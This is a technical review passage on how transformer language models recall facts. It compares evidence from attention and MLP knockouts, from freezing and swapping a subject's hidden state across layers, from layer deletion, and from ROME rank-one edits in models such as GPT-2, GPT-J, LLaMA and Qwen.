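One subject head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for basketball players but promotes no other sport. In the athlete experiments, the sport was readable after layer 6 of the same model. These results suggest that the state can hold an attribute for about fifteen layers before a head uses it, though MLPs in the layers between might strengthen or rewrite it.

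Relation heads raise answers of the right type in general, without favoring the correct one. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with their outputs on prompts about other subjects, performance didn't fall on average. MLPs at the final position do much the same as relation heads, and they raised the correct answer by less than some of the other answers.

The model's other top predictions fit this explanation. For the country of the Colosseum, Pythia's three highest-scoring words are Italy, Albania and Rome. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is the Colosseum's city, so only Italy receives support both as a country and for its connection to the Colosseum.

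Additive recall makes knockouts harder to interpret. Removing one of five contributing heads may leave the right answer as the top prediction, which can make a component that contributes to recall look unnecessary. Even if the final position can't read the subject, the relation heads still promote "Italy" along with other countries. This may explain part of the probability that survived Geva and colleagues' attention knockout. Chughtai and colleagues didn't measure how important each mechanism is, and their method counts only what a component writes directly into the prediction. It therefore omits the indirect contribution of an MLP that prepares information for a later head.

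### Heads and MLPs at the final position

If late MLPs only promote the right type of answer, they can't supply the attribute missing from the identity account. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* seems to contradict this, because it says a deep MLP turns the country into its capital, much like a function that takes "France" and returns "Paris".

The main experiments use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts that combine 15 countries with 15 wordings. The two attention heads that matter most are in layers 9 and 10. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points towards its name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

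The layer 9 head also converts some countries into capitals by itself, and it can do so even from a country's raw starting vector, before any layer has enriched it. This is a clear example of the mappings that Geva and colleagues describe, and in this case the subject's state need not contain the capital.

To analyse the MLPs, the researchers approximated each one's output as a weighted sum of the same layer's head outputs and the incoming state, plus a constant vector $b$:

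$$m \approx b + \sum_j w_j\, a_j + w_r\, h$$

The approximation is fairly accurate, since substituting it for the real MLPs hardly changed the average score of the correct capital. In layer 9, the MLP slightly amplified the head that carries the country. In layer 10, where the capital overtakes the country, the MLP's output was almost at right angles to both words. But within the plane defined by the two words, the constant $b$ pointed very nearly from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946.

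The paper treats this as the function being applied, but the formula uses the same $b$ for all 225 prompts, so $b$ can't contain Paris for France and Rome for Italy. It can only push away from countries in general and towards capitals in general, which is close to what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. As far as the approximation holds, the choice of Paris must therefore come from a head's weights or from the subject's state. This is still consistent with the identity account, but it makes the attention heads a better candidate than the late MLPs for where the missing attribute is stored.

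The last layer then lowers the probability of the answer. Its heads add frequent words such as "and", and its MLP moves the state towards an average word. Undoing both effects raised the capital's average probability from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent. Knockout results that rely on the final probability therefore also depend on this suppression.

### The same knockouts in other model families

Nearly all these results come from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) extends the comparison to 17 models, including LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. When the researchers corrupted the subject and then restored single components, early MLPs had the largest effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention had the largest effect there in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model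 built on it.

Severing the most influential attention or MLP layers gave a different picture. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the Qwen models rely on MLPs as heavily as LLaMA does. The researchers argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. The comparison also shares a weakness with Meng and colleagues' version, since attention in a restored run already reads a corrupted name.

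They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs greatly reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Removing early attention outputs also greatly reduced it in the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models. As with Geva and colleagues' test, the drop shows that the models depend on those layers, but it doesn't show that the layers store the attributes.

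In a further restoration test with one-token subjects, early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so joining the pieces of a name cannot be the whole explanation for the difference. A head that attends to the subject's own position applies its fixed map to that token, and the map can contain associations. Attention may also bring in earlier words of the prompt. The researchers compared MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none accounted for the difference.

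The divide does not follow model families exactly. LLaMA-3.1-8B depends on early MLPs, but in LLaMA-3.2-3B the clear drop came from removing early attention. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen depended on both, and the results for the 7-billion-parameter version were inconsistent.

The evidence therefore does not establish that MLPs build the subject's state in general, or that attention does so in all Qwen models. The importance of the early layers is better supported across these models, whether MLPs or attention contribute more. Hochman and colleagues report early functional plateaus in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The cross-architecture study tested Qwen 2.5, not Qwen3, but if the two generations are alike, a state can become sufficient early in both the LLaMA and Qwen families even though different components build it.

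## Freezing the subject's state from one layer onward

When an experimenter restores or damages the subject's state at one layer, the layers above go on changing it, so the result can't show when the state was ready. Freezing discards those later changes. The experimenter runs the prompt as usual up to layer $\ell$, then puts the subject's states from that layer in place of all its later ones:

$$h_i^{(k)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every layer } k > \ell \text{ and every subject token } i$$

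The rest of the prompt runs through every layer as usual. If the model still answers "German" with the hidden state for "Angela Merkel" frozen at layer 9, the answer doesn't depend on the updates that higher layers would have made to that state. The state has then reached a functional plateau, even if its direction or readable content changes above layer 9 in a normal run.

### How later layers read an early state

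Later layers still read a frozen state, each with its own weights. To let other tokens attend to the subject, layer $k$ computes a key and a value from the subject's state:

$$\mathrm{key} = W_K^{(k)} N(h), \qquad \mathrm{value} = W_V^{(k)} N(h)$$

The key helps to determine how much attention another token pays to the subject, and the value is what that token receives. (Most current models also rotate the key to encode the token's position.)

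Hidden states often grow longer with depth, so a state from layer 5 may be much shorter than the states that layer 30 normally reads. Normalisation removes this difference. In LLaMA and Qwen models, it divides the state by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$:

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,h}{\|h\|}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N(ch) = N(h) \ \text{ for } c > 0$$

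where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Only the direction of the state matters to the later layer.

Freezing can even make an attribute easier to read. Suppose Merkel's state after layer 5 has length 10, including a component of length 2 in the direction for German, and later layers add unrelated vectors at right angles to that direction until the state's length is 40. The German component is then 5 per cent of the state's length in the ordinary run but still 20 per cent in the frozen state, so after normalisation it is four times as strong in the frozen state.

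Normalisation doesn't make the two states interchangeable, though. They still point in different directions, and inputs of a standard length can produce keys of different lengths. Qwen3 also normalises its keys, but Llama 3.1 doesn't, so a key of the wrong length directly changes the attention score in Llama. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) had this problem when using a linear map to predict the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B's upper layers from its state after 12 layers. Correcting the keys' length removed half of the added prediction error. The paper didn't apply this correction to plain freezing, which could have the same mismatch.

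Later layers may need to read a token even when they don't need to update it. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, froze all prompt tokens except the last across the top third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell only from 81.5 to 80.2 per cent. When they gave those layers no keys or values from the frozen tokens, accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent. Some of that drop may come from losing the sink token rather than the prompt's content. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) fine-tunes models to work without most prompt tokens' keys and values in the upper layers, so the dependence isn't inherent in the architecture.

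### Freezing every earlier token

Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, froze the hidden state of every token except the last, from which the model predicts the next token. They asked Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, for the capitals of 194 countries. The prompt included one worked example so that the models would reply with only the capital, and only exact matches counted as correct.

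All three models performed about as well as normal when the subject's state was frozen after roughly 15 or more layers, and at about chance level when it was frozen much earlier. The change was usually abrupt. In Llama2-7B, accuracy rose above chance after layer 8.

In another test, they replaced the earlier tokens' states at one layer with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the coordinates of the real states. The models tolerated this only from about layers 20 to 25 upward. Unlike a frozen state, a random one doesn't identify the country. So between about layers 15 and 20, the models still needed to read the earlier tokens' states but no longer needed to update them.

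The plateau started later on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, so the early start for capitals does not hold for all prompts. Llama2-7B matched its normal accuracy when frozen from layer 20, Yi-6B from layer 25, and Mistral-7B only after 30 of its 32 layers. SQuAD answers are in the prompt, and the states have to encode how the words of the passage relate to one another, whereas a capital comes from the weights and the prompt only has to specify the country and the question.

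### Finding the end of the plateau by swapping

Freezing the subject's state at a very high layer always preserves the model's prediction, because the final position has already received the necessary information by then. Freezing can therefore show where a functional plateau starts, but not where the model stops using the subject.

Ben Artzy and Schwartz found the other boundary by swapping hidden states between runs. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from the same layer of another run, using pairs of countries with the same number of tokens. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower or middle layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in roughly the top third.

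| Layer of the intervention | Italy frozen from there | France swapped in there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the state is ready | Answer lost | Paris |
| During the plateau | Rome | Paris |
| After the handoff | Rome | Rome |

From about layer 15 to about layer 21 in these models, freezing the subject's state preserves the answer and swapping it changes the answer, so the state is both ready and still in use. The upper limit is less exact than the sharp switch from Paris to Rome suggests. If several heads read the country at different layers, the answer switches when Italy's contribution outweighs France's, and some heads may still read the country after about layer 21.

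### The attribute-sufficient layer in LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3

Hochman and colleagues froze only the subject's tokens and did so prompt by prompt. For each model they took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact with a single-token answer that the model gets right. The attribute-sufficient layer is the lowest one at which freezing leaves the answer unchanged:

$$\ell_{attr} = \min\{\ell : \text{the answer with the subject frozen at } \ell \text{ equals the normal answer}\}$$

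In the paper's example, freezing the hidden state of Merkel's name too early makes the model continue with a word such as "The", while freezing it at layer 9 makes it continue with "German".

The mean sufficient layer was 4.61 in the 32-layer LLaMA 3.1 8B and 7.97 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B. Since layers are numbered from 0, the subject went through between five and six layers of LLaMA on average, and about nine of Qwen. For some prompts in both models, the sufficient layer was as high as 15 or even 20.

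The model still uses the subject's state above the sufficient layer. When Hochman and colleagues replaced that state above this layer with another subject's, the model stopped giving the right answer in 99.5 per cent of cases for LLaMA and 99.4 per cent for Qwen. The fact that freezing works from an early layer therefore doesn't show that the information has already left the subject's position.

They didn't measure where the plateau ends, but another study gives a rough limit for LLaMA. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked how the model's prediction changes across layers and found that single-token answers first appear around layer 20 in Llama3-8B. By then, attention must have carried at least some information about the subject to the final position. If the two closely related models behave alike, the plateau could last up to about fifteen layers for an average prompt.

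### Why the two studies give different starting layers

The figures of fifteen layers and five or six can be reconciled because they summarise different things. Ben Artzy and Schwartz measured when accuracy over the whole set returns to normal, which depends on the slowest countries. Hochman and colleagues averaged over prompts. If nine prompts in ten were ready at layer 5 and the rest at layer 15, the mean would be layer 6, yet accuracy over the whole set would not fully recover until layer 15. Hochman and colleagues do report late cases, so this is a real possibility.

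The sufficient layer is also biased towards low values because it is defined as the first layer at which freezing works, whether or not freezing works at the layers above it. If freezing worked at layer 4, failed from 5 to 7 and worked again from 8, the prompt's sufficient layer would be 4. An accuracy curve would include the failures at layers 5 to 7.

Ben Artzy and Schwartz also tested a harder condition, in which they froze all earlier tokens. This stops the model from further processing the worked example and the words of the question, and some of that processing may be necessary even if the country's state is complete. In "What is the capital of Italy?", for example, information about the country could pass to the question mark before it reaches the final position.

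The length of the answer also matters. An exact match requires every token of a capital's name. When the model writes the second token, Ben Artzy and Schwartz freeze the states at the preceding positions too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that in Llama3-8B, the first token of a multi-token answer appears later than a single-token answer, at around layer 25 instead of 20. Hochman and colleagues used only single-token answers.

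The studies have no model in common, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Running both kinds of freezing on the same prompts in LLaMA 3.1 8B would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### A minimal path for Angela Merkel

The subject's state needs no updates after the attribute-sufficient layer, but some of the layers below it may also be unnecessary. Hochman and colleagues therefore searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that can produce the answer but no longer can if any layer is removed. To supply misleading states, they used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The names in the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

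1. Freezing shows that layer 9 is sufficient, so the path must end there or lower.
2. The search feeds the starting vectors of "Angela Merkel" directly into a higher layer. At every layer the jump passes over, the name's tokens have Bill Gates's states. A jump into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so it fails. A jump into layer 4 gives "German", which makes layer 4 the first step.
3. The search feeds the output of layer 4 directly into a higher layer, again with Gates's states in between. The highest layer that works is 8, which makes it the second step.
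4. The search continues in this way until it reaches layer 9, or until freezing the latest output already gives "German".

A jump counts as successful only if the model answers correctly both when the layers above the path run normally and when the experimenters also freeze the state at layer 9. Because every jump is the longest one that works, dropping layer 4 from the path would require a jump that has already failed.

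This is a demanding test because any token that reads the name in a skipped layer receives information about Gates, and the path must still produce "German". The test also changes the input to the remaining layers. Layer 4 normally receives Merkel's name after four other layers have processed it, whereas here it receives the raw starting vectors. The path therefore shows which layers can produce the answer in this arrangement, but the layers may divide the work differently in an ordinary run with Merkel's name.

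On average, a path contained about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. (Hochman and colleagues give lengths of 5.91 and 7.97 because they count the starting vectors as a step.) LLaMA's paths skipped an average of 0.7 layers and Qwen's skipped 2.0. At least one layer was skipped in 78.6 per cent of Qwen's paths and 33.1 per cent of LLaMA's. The claim that factual retrieval is "non-contiguous" therefore fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the facts needed every layer up to the end of the path.

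The need for several layers is good evidence that no single layer can turn a raw name into a finished attribute. It is less clear that each layer on the path stores part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues say that a path layer may extract the attribute from the weights, prepare the state for that extraction, or put the result into a usable form. Joining "Angela" to "Merkel" would be an example of preparation.

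Some broad relations, such as a place's continent, needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. But the pattern was inconsistent, and relations that needed many layers in one model often didn't in the other.

### Alternative paths through deeper layers

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the attribute-sufficient layer, so the jumps could extend all the way up the network. They found a second, different path for 80.1 per cent of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen.

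| Average over paths | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, with starting vectors | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In about a third of prompts, the beginning of the primary path also worked when joined to the end of the alternative path. These joined paths show that the two original paths can do equivalent work in different numbers of steps. They are also the clearest evidence in this study for the redundancy account, because they are additional combinations of layers that reach the same answer.

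The greedy search tests only a small share of the possible combinations and uses only two upper limits, the sufficient layer and the top of the model. Hochman and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound on the true redundancy.

The end layer of the deeper, alternative path depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of Gates's states, the primary paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen, about three to four layers higher than with Gates's states. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the misleading states force the model to compute the attribute earlier so that it can override them. An alternative path ending at layer 14 is therefore no reason to look for a second copy of the fact there.

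Hochman and colleagues leave open the possibility that the deeper paths are only left over from training. If so, the middle layers could supply the attribute but wouldn't normally do so.

### When the sufficient state is not enough by itself

Freezing changes only the states above the chosen layer. Below it, other tokens can still attend to Merkel's normal states, so "sufficient" here means sufficient when the earlier layers have run normally. To measure how much the result depends on those layers, Hochman and colleagues inserted the state from the end of each path into different sets of layers. For the primary paths, the table shows the share of cases in which the model then failed to give the right answer.

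| States at the subject's tokens | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient state in all later layers, another subject's states in all earlier ones | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Sufficient state in later layers and path layers, another subject's states only in skipped layers | 34.45% | 53.2% |
| Sufficient state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.65% |

The first row limits the claim of an early plateau most directly. In nearly half of the LLaMA cases and more than half of the Qwen cases, the finished state couldn't produce the answer when the earlier layers belonged to someone else. (For the alternative paths, the figure was about 77 per cent in both models.)

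These failures may occur because other tokens need information that they normally read from Merkel's name in the early layers, or because Gates's early states push the model towards "English" so strongly that Merkel's later state can't outweigh them. The version in the third row contains no trace of Gates but still fails often, so conflicting information can't be the whole explanation. However, the early layers in that version read a state unlike any they normally receive, which may itself cause failures.

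Another test shows that early reading by other tokens often matters. Hochman and colleagues replaced the input to each path layer with another subject's state, then restored the correct output at the subject. This stops other tokens from reading the right name in that layer but leaves the path uninterrupted. In 50.1 per cent of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass correct information to later tokens. These paths were longer on average.

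In about 15 per cent of all paths, that already applied to layer 0, where attention reads the raw starting vectors. A specific fact about Merkel seems unlikely to be available there. Later tokens may be picking up part of her name, or a more general cue, such as that it is a name. The first possibility fits the identity account. For such prompts, treating the subject's later state as the only route from the name to the answer would be misleading.

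### Similar tests on whole prompts

No independent group appears to have repeated the subject-only experiment on facts. The closest checks come from engineers who freeze long prompts to save computation, and their results give some support to a plateau in the upper layers.

He et al. froze all prompt tokens except the last after 22 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 67.4 per cent. In Qwen3-VL-8B, freezing the top half of the layers lowered the score on maths problems by three points, but the score on questions about long documents fell from 65.5 to 34.7. Freezing the top 60 per cent sharply lowered both scores. So the plateau's apparent starting point depends on the task, as it did in Ben Artzy and Schwartz's experiments.

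The same study shows that a functional plateau doesn't require a geometric one. Across the top third of Qwen3-VL-8B, the cosine between the frozen states and those of a normal run fell to 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, and the cosine for the values fell as low as 0.46. Yet the cosine for the attention outputs at the tokens being generated stayed above 0.96. He and colleagues think that averaging over many tokens smooths out the differences. Attention to the sink token or to recently generated tokens could also keep the output stable, so the 0.96 figure is weak evidence about the effect of freezing any one name.

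Johnston and Smith tested plain freezing on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the closest match to the models that Hochman and colleagues used. They froze all but the last 4,096 tokens of long texts. In Qwen3-8B, freezing after nine layers did not measurably increase the average prediction error on text that the model couldn't copy from earlier in the document. Nine layers is close to the average start of the plateau for facts in the same model.

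But they warn that averages understate the damage, because most words in a document don't depend on distant text. When the model had to find an item hidden in the frozen part, it scored 44 per cent if freezing began after 13 layers and 98.9 per cent if it began after 22. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 12 per cent after 12 layers, 84 per cent after 16 and 95 per cent after 20. To retrieve a hidden item, the states have to represent which number or word goes with which label in that particular text. The weights don't store those pairings, so the need to start freezing later doesn't contradict an early plateau for Merkel's mother tongue. It does show that LLaMA's processing of a token isn't complete for every purpose by layer 5.

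### From a frozen state to a stored fact

Merkel's state could be ready after layer 5 even if layers 0 to 5 don't store her mother tongue. The state may contain only her identity, which later components could turn into "German". Those components could include the heads in which Geva and colleagues found mappings from subjects to attributes. Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the full name along the primary paths and found it in only 12.9 per cent of LLaMA's paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's, so the identity would usually have to be represented as something other than a spelled-out name.

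Later layers at the subject may also write the fact again in every ordinary run, even though the answer doesn't need those updates. If so, the later weights might restore the old answer after an edit that changes only the early ones. Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation for why the best layers to edit often differ from the layers that tracing identifies.

In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the subject, so the early layers may look up only the attribute that the question asks for. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found that paths ended later in LLaMA when the subject came first, but not in Qwen, though they caution that the sample was small. In GPT-J, at least, Hernandez and colleagues could read many attributes from prompts containing only the subject, so the question isn't always necessary.

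Some early successes may be educated guesses like those *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* found among GPT-2 XL's correct answers to CounterFact prompts. If guesses need fewer layers than memorised facts, they lower the average attribute-sufficient layer.

The test also measures success coarsely, by checking only whether the most likely answer changes. If freezing reduces the probability of "German" from 60 to 15 per cent and no other word scores higher, the prompt counts as unchanged, even though the discarded updates supplied most of the model's confidence. For single-token answers, measuring the probability lost at each frozen layer would reveal this without any new intervention.

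Two studies of whole prompts suggest that the loss varies a great deal. In *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had the upper layers of five models read the prompt tokens' state from an earlier layer. The predicted probabilities shifted by less than 0.1 nats per token, compared with 6.8 to 11.1 when the prediction was computed directly from that earlier state. But these models mix attention with other ways of storing earlier tokens, and the state came from 63 to 89 per cent of the way up. Johnston and Smith froze distant text after 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which added about 0.5 nats of error per token. That is equivalent to cutting the probability of each correct next token by about 40 per cent.

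A stricter experiment could separate some of these possibilities. The experimenter would take Merkel's state from a prompt that contains only her name, freeze it from layer 5 onward in the mother-tongue prompt, and measure the probability of "German". If that probability stayed high, the model would be answering from a state that could not have depended on the question. A native-language probe trained on other people's states at layer 5 could then test whether the language is readable there. If the probe succeeded on names that give no hint of the language, that would favour early lookup. If it failed while the frozen state still produced the answer, the identity account would become more plausible, though the probe might have missed an attribute in a form that the attention heads can use.

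## Removing layers and changing weights

A claim about where a model stores a fact is a claim about its weights. Freezing changes only hidden states, so it can show that Merkel's state is ready after layer 5 but not which weights made it ready. Other experiments change the weights by deleting whole layers, rewriting one matrix or combining two versions of a model. They give little direct evidence about plateaus, and only about functional ones, but they test the mid-layer account's assumption that the layers where tracing locates a fact are the layers that store it.

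### Deleting and swapping layers

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an experimenter can delete a layer and pass its input straight to the next layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of this kind, in which only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the model's prediction error.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In separate runs, they swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions on ordinary text.

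Deleting or swapping layers did the most damage at the two ends of the network. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely tolerated it. In the middle, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer, so their order seems to matter less there than their presence.

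These averages could hide a large loss of facts. If 3 tokens in 100 depended on a recalled fact and removing layers changed the model's prediction for all 3, agreement with the intact model would fall by only 3 percentage points.

Deletion also affects every token at once. Removing layer 10 from a run on the Merkel prompt discards its updates to the name, "mother tongue" and "is", along with anything its attention heads would have moved between them. If the answer is lost, the experimenter can't tell which of these mattered. If the answer survives, the model could do without layer 10 at the subject. A functional plateau from layer 5 to layer 20 is a much stronger claim, that the model can do without all fifteen updates together. Deleting the layers one at a time doesn't test this, because the other fourteen can make up for the missing one.

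### Four stages of inference

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Where | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Early layers | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Builds up features of each token from its context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turns those features into candidate next tokens |
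| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Suppresses unlikely candidates and leftover features |

Attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, as the first stage requires. For example, one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B brings information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed no confident prediction of the next token.

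The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the MLPs. "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, appear from about the midpoint and are most common around 85 per cent of the way up. "Suppression neurons", which lower such scores, outnumber them in the last few layers. In a test of whether the next token would end in "-ing", groups of prediction neurons predicted the ending better than single ones, which fits the idea of an ensemble. Running five consecutive layers from the upper half a second time also made the model's predictions more confident.

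A subject state that is sufficient by layer 5 of 32 may still be consistent with the second stage, because the stages are averages over all kinds of tokens. Lad and colleagues warn that the stage boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different paths, so Merkel's name could finish its second stage long before most words do. Their claim that this stage involves stored facts relies on earlier work, including the tracing by Meng and colleagues and the knockouts by Geva and colleagues, so the four stages are not independent support for the mid-layer account.

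They also found blocks of layers with similar representations, using a measure called centred kernel alignment. It compares the pattern of similarities among many states at one layer with the pattern at another. Rotating all the states together doesn't change the result, so a block is not the same thing as a geometric plateau.

### Recall compared with other abilities

If middle layers specialised in storing facts, one might expect deleting them to harm recall more than other abilities. For single layers, the available comparison with maths points the other way. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. On maths problems, zeroing the most critical layers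 cost 60 to 80 per cent. Those were layers 15 and 18 in Llama and layer 23 in Qwen, and they stayed critical in versions of the models with further training. (The trivia figures presumably leave out the very first layers, without which the models couldn't write coherent text.)

Part of this contrast may come from the length of the answers. If deleting a layer spoiled one token in a hundred, a one-token answer would be unaffected 99 per cent of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37 per cent of the time. But length can't explain why a few layers matter so much more than their neighbours, so those layers probably do something specific for maths.

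The absence of a critical layer for trivia doesn't show that each fact has several copies. Suppose each fact depended on just one of 20 layers, and the facts were spread evenly among them. Deleting any one layer would then lose only 5 per cent of the facts, even though none had a backup. If each fact needed three of the 20 layers, the loss would be 15 per cent. Under the redundancy account, most facts would instead survive no matter which single layer was deleted. An accuracy curve alone can't separate these cases, but comparing which questions fail after each deletion would.

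Nepal and colleagues also grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their hidden states, then checked how closely the groups at each layer matched those at the first layer. For maths, the groups changed sharply around the critical layers, while for trivia they changed very little at any depth. The stable groups for trivia are not evidence of a geometric plateau either. The analysis used one prompt per task, and the researchers call it exploratory.

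The measured effect of deleting layers also depends on how answers are scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two models in which Hochman and colleagues found early functional plateaus, and tested them on MMLU exam questions. When scoring used the probabilities of given answers, only deleting the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the models had to write out an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

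Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning depends on deeper ones. This would support the early-lookup account, but the tasks are a poor test of it. In one of them, HellaSwag, the model must identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In another, it must give the value that belongs to a given key, and the usual form of that task lists the pairs in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored them. Early layers would be essential for both tasks even if they held no facts, because every later layer depends on them to process the words.

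Song and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. Deleting layers reduced performance less when the evidence was present, and the difference was largest for the middle and deeper layers. Those layers may therefore contribute more when the model has to answer from memory, though they could equally help it reason from what it remembers.

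A model can also stop giving the original answer to a question while still storing the fact. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a pruned model, one with part of its network removed. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one answered "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with 1427. The first token of the original answer still ranked third in the pruned model's predictions, and the pruned model still picked the right date from a list. So a drop in accuracy after a layer is removed is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

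### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose a layer for editing. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of a single MLP, $W_{out}$, and treats it as a lookup table from keys to values. The key is the MLP's inner activation at the last subject token, and the value is the MLP's output there:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{in}N(h+a)\big), \qquad v = W_{out}\,k$$

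Suppose an experimenter wants the model to give Merkel's mother tongue as French.

1. The experimenter runs "Angela Merkel" in several contexts and averages the keys at the last token to get $k_*$.
2. An optimiser searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "French" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective discourages changes to the model's general description of Merkel.
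3. The experimenter changes $W_{out}$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

Writing $W$ for the old matrix, the new one is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys from a large body of ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank one" means, so it can only add multiples of a single vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to the MLP's output. Any other key $k$ receives the fraction

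$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

of that change. If keys were spread equally in all directions, a key of the same length as $k_*$ and with a cosine of 0.1 to it would receive a tenth of the change.

The second step limits what a successful edit can show about storage. It optimises a vector to make the later layers produce "French" without locating the weights that produced "German", so the edit may leave those weights unchanged.

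### Edits in layers that tracing does not pick out

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. In one example, the aim was to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. They traced the effect of each fact's MLP states in windows of five layers, edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers of 28, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability the false answer made:

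$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit by default in GPT-J. For some facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3, and for others in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 scored 99 per cent on average. Across facts, the tracing effect at layer 6 had a correlation of −0.13 with edit success there, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

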